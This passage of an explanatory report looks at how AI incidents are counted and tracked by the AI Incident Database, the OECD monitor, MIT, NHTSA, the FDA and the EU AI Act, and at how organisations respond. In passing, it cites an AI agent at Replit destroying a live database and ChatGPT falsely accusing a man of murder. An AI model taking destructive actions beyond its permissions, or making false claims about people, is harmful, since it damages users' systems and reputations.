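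Editors also decide by hand which news reports describe the same event (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*). These decisions greatly affect the total number of incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from March 2026 of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident.

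The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, automates nearly all of this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model looks for earlier entries about the same event. According to the OECD, the monitor's total was about 17,048 in mid-September 2026, so it has since grown by roughly 33 entries a day.

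According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT tracker uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of harm and severity, so it is not an independent count.

### Why the totals can't give a failure rate

All three records depend mainly on the press, so they miss events that no journalist covered. They also depend on where contributors search. The AI Incident Database credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has 93. Between May and July 2026, he searched Kosovo's local news for AI-made political videos and similar material. At least 15 of that period's 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

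General incident databases leave out many failures that specialist collections record. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions has more entries than the AI Incident Database has for all kinds of AI harm.

Automatic collection finds more events but adds noise. On 4 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* added two separate hazards for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which was set off by investors' fears about AI and encryption. The next day it added another for a speech in which the head of MI6 warned about AI. The OECD says that news articles published more than four days after an event are also likely to become a separate entry.

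Labels are uncertain even when people assign them. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final verdict at least that well. But when the models assigned each incident a risk level under EU law, four of the eight did worse than chance until the researchers rewrote the instructions.

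Even perfect incident records would not give a failure rate without a count of uses. Suppose one transcription system has 20 recorded incidents in ten million uses and another has five in 100,000. The second has fewer incidents but 25 times as many per use. None of the three records includes the number of uses.

### How much of the growth is system failure?

Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Atherton told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer press attention. Much of the rest of the increase comes from people using AI to deceive others. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, and since 2023 incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation combined.

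The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all the incidents in the MIT tracker are labeled "intentional". By contrast, In-Q-Tel (2026), an American investment firm that works with intelligence agencies, cites an analysis of 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021 in which 95% were unintentional. In Atherton's latest batch, scams, influence operations, sexual images and other misuse of people's identities account for 76 of the 148 new incidents. Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records account for 19, and vehicles, robots and other physical systems for 18.

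The share of incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but the number of such incidents may still have risen. For example, if they went from 60 incidents out of 100 to 120 out of 300, their share would fall from 60% to 40% while their number doubled. The total number of incidents is also poor evidence that AI systems are becoming less reliable, because it includes a great deal of fraud, in which the AI usually did what its user wanted.

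### What companies have to report

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The reports include crashes that no journalist would cover, but a crash may be counted twice if a carmaker and an operator both report it. The reports also don't include the miles driven, and they can miss crashes that don't show up in a company's own data, as the gaps in Tesla's crash data showed.

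American medical device makers must report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. They also recall faulty products, though a recall may involve only a software correction. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

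Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. That fits the argument for stronger testing before release, but few AI devices of any kind have had trials, so it doesn't prove that skipping them caused the recalls. A recall also requires someone to find the fault, which is more likely when a company monitors its product well. Recalling a product doesn't prove that the fault is fixed, either. NHTSA, for example, is still examining whether Waymo's school bus fix worked.

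Injury reports are harder to interpret. Reuters reported in February 2026 on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In the three years or so before its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. The FDA had not confirmed the reports, and the current owner, Integra LifeSciences, said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury. A fair comparison would require the number of operations before and after the change, and an investigation of what the software displayed during each reported incident.

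The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers will have to report as soon as they establish a probable link to their system, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or ten days for a death. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Makers of medical devices will still report most harm under separate European device rules.

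### What do organisations do after an incident?

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, analysed 9,705 entries from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. They used a language model to extract responses to each incident from one news article per entry. The model identified at least one response in about 71% of the articles.

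They sorted the responses into eight broad categories: governance, technical safeguards, operating procedures, transparency, restrictions on the system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. An entry could have several labels. The table gives the four categories they added to an existing scheme and three common or notable narrower types. Its ranges cover the three collections.

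| Response | Share of entries with a response |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting or disclosing the incident | 29–42% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 13–16% |
| Training and support for staff, users or victims | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

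These figures describe what the press reported, including promises that companies may not have kept. Engineering repairs are probably undercounted because most of them, unlike lawsuits, are not public. For the AI Incident Database, the researchers used the first report linked to each incident, which often came out before anyone could have found the cause. The low figure for denial is doubtful because the press rarely reports a company's silence. Since the collections contain so many fraud cases, many of the police investigations presumably concerned criminals rather than faulty systems.

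Few of the common responses to a failure remove its cause by themselves. An investigation can identify the fault, but someone still has to change the system. A restriction prevents further failures only while it lasts. After readers found errors in AI-written articles at the technology site CNET, the company corrected more than half of the articles and paused the tool, but journalists later reported that it was preparing to use the tool again. Compensation helps the victim and gives the company a reason to fix the system, but Air Canada could have paid Jake Moffatt without changing its chatbot.

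Responses that address the causes of failures change the data, the software, its permissions or the procedure around it. Replit, for example, separated its test and live databases. ChatGPT, which falsely told a Norwegian man that he had killed two of his sons, now searches current news when it looks for information. This gives the model sources to use instead of guessing, though it can still misread them. Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure whether any response prevented a repeat. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same systems for months or years afterwards.

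### Should AI have an aviation-style system?

Supporters of compulsory reporting point to aviation, where investigators study accidents and the whole industry learns from them. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, though better engines, navigation and training also contributed. A shared record would still help when companies face the same fault. PocketOS, for example, lost its database to a Railway command that had already caused problems for another customer.

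McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies don't volunteer detailed accounts of failures mainly because these accounts, though useful to engineers, would also help the lawyers of anyone who sues. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies would contribute to it, but they largely haven't. A legal duty to report would overcome some of this reluctance, but it could also encourage companies to investigate less so that they have less to report.

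Reportable incidents are much harder to define in AI than in aviation. An aircraft accident is usually obvious, while a biased shortlist or a wrong summary may look normal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that AI incidents still had no agreed definition in July 2025. A broad reporting duty could overwhelm a regulator with trivial chatbot errors, while a narrow one would exclude the kind of near misses that aviation learns so much from.

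McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, which already have reporting systems. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and create a path to federal reporting. Companies can already confidentially share details of attacks through a site run by the non-profit MITRE, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Starting with security incidents is politically easier, but it would do little about wrongful arrests or missed diagnoses.

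Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. American aircraft operators must report accidents to the NTSB, while pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA and usually escape a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. A similar combination would suit AI. Mandatory reporting is most justified for deaths, serious injuries and wrongful detention, which are rare enough to investigate and serious enough to justify the cost. Companies should also have to report how often their systems are used, so that regulators can calculate incident rates. For near misses, protection from punishment would probably produce more honest reports than a legal duty to report.
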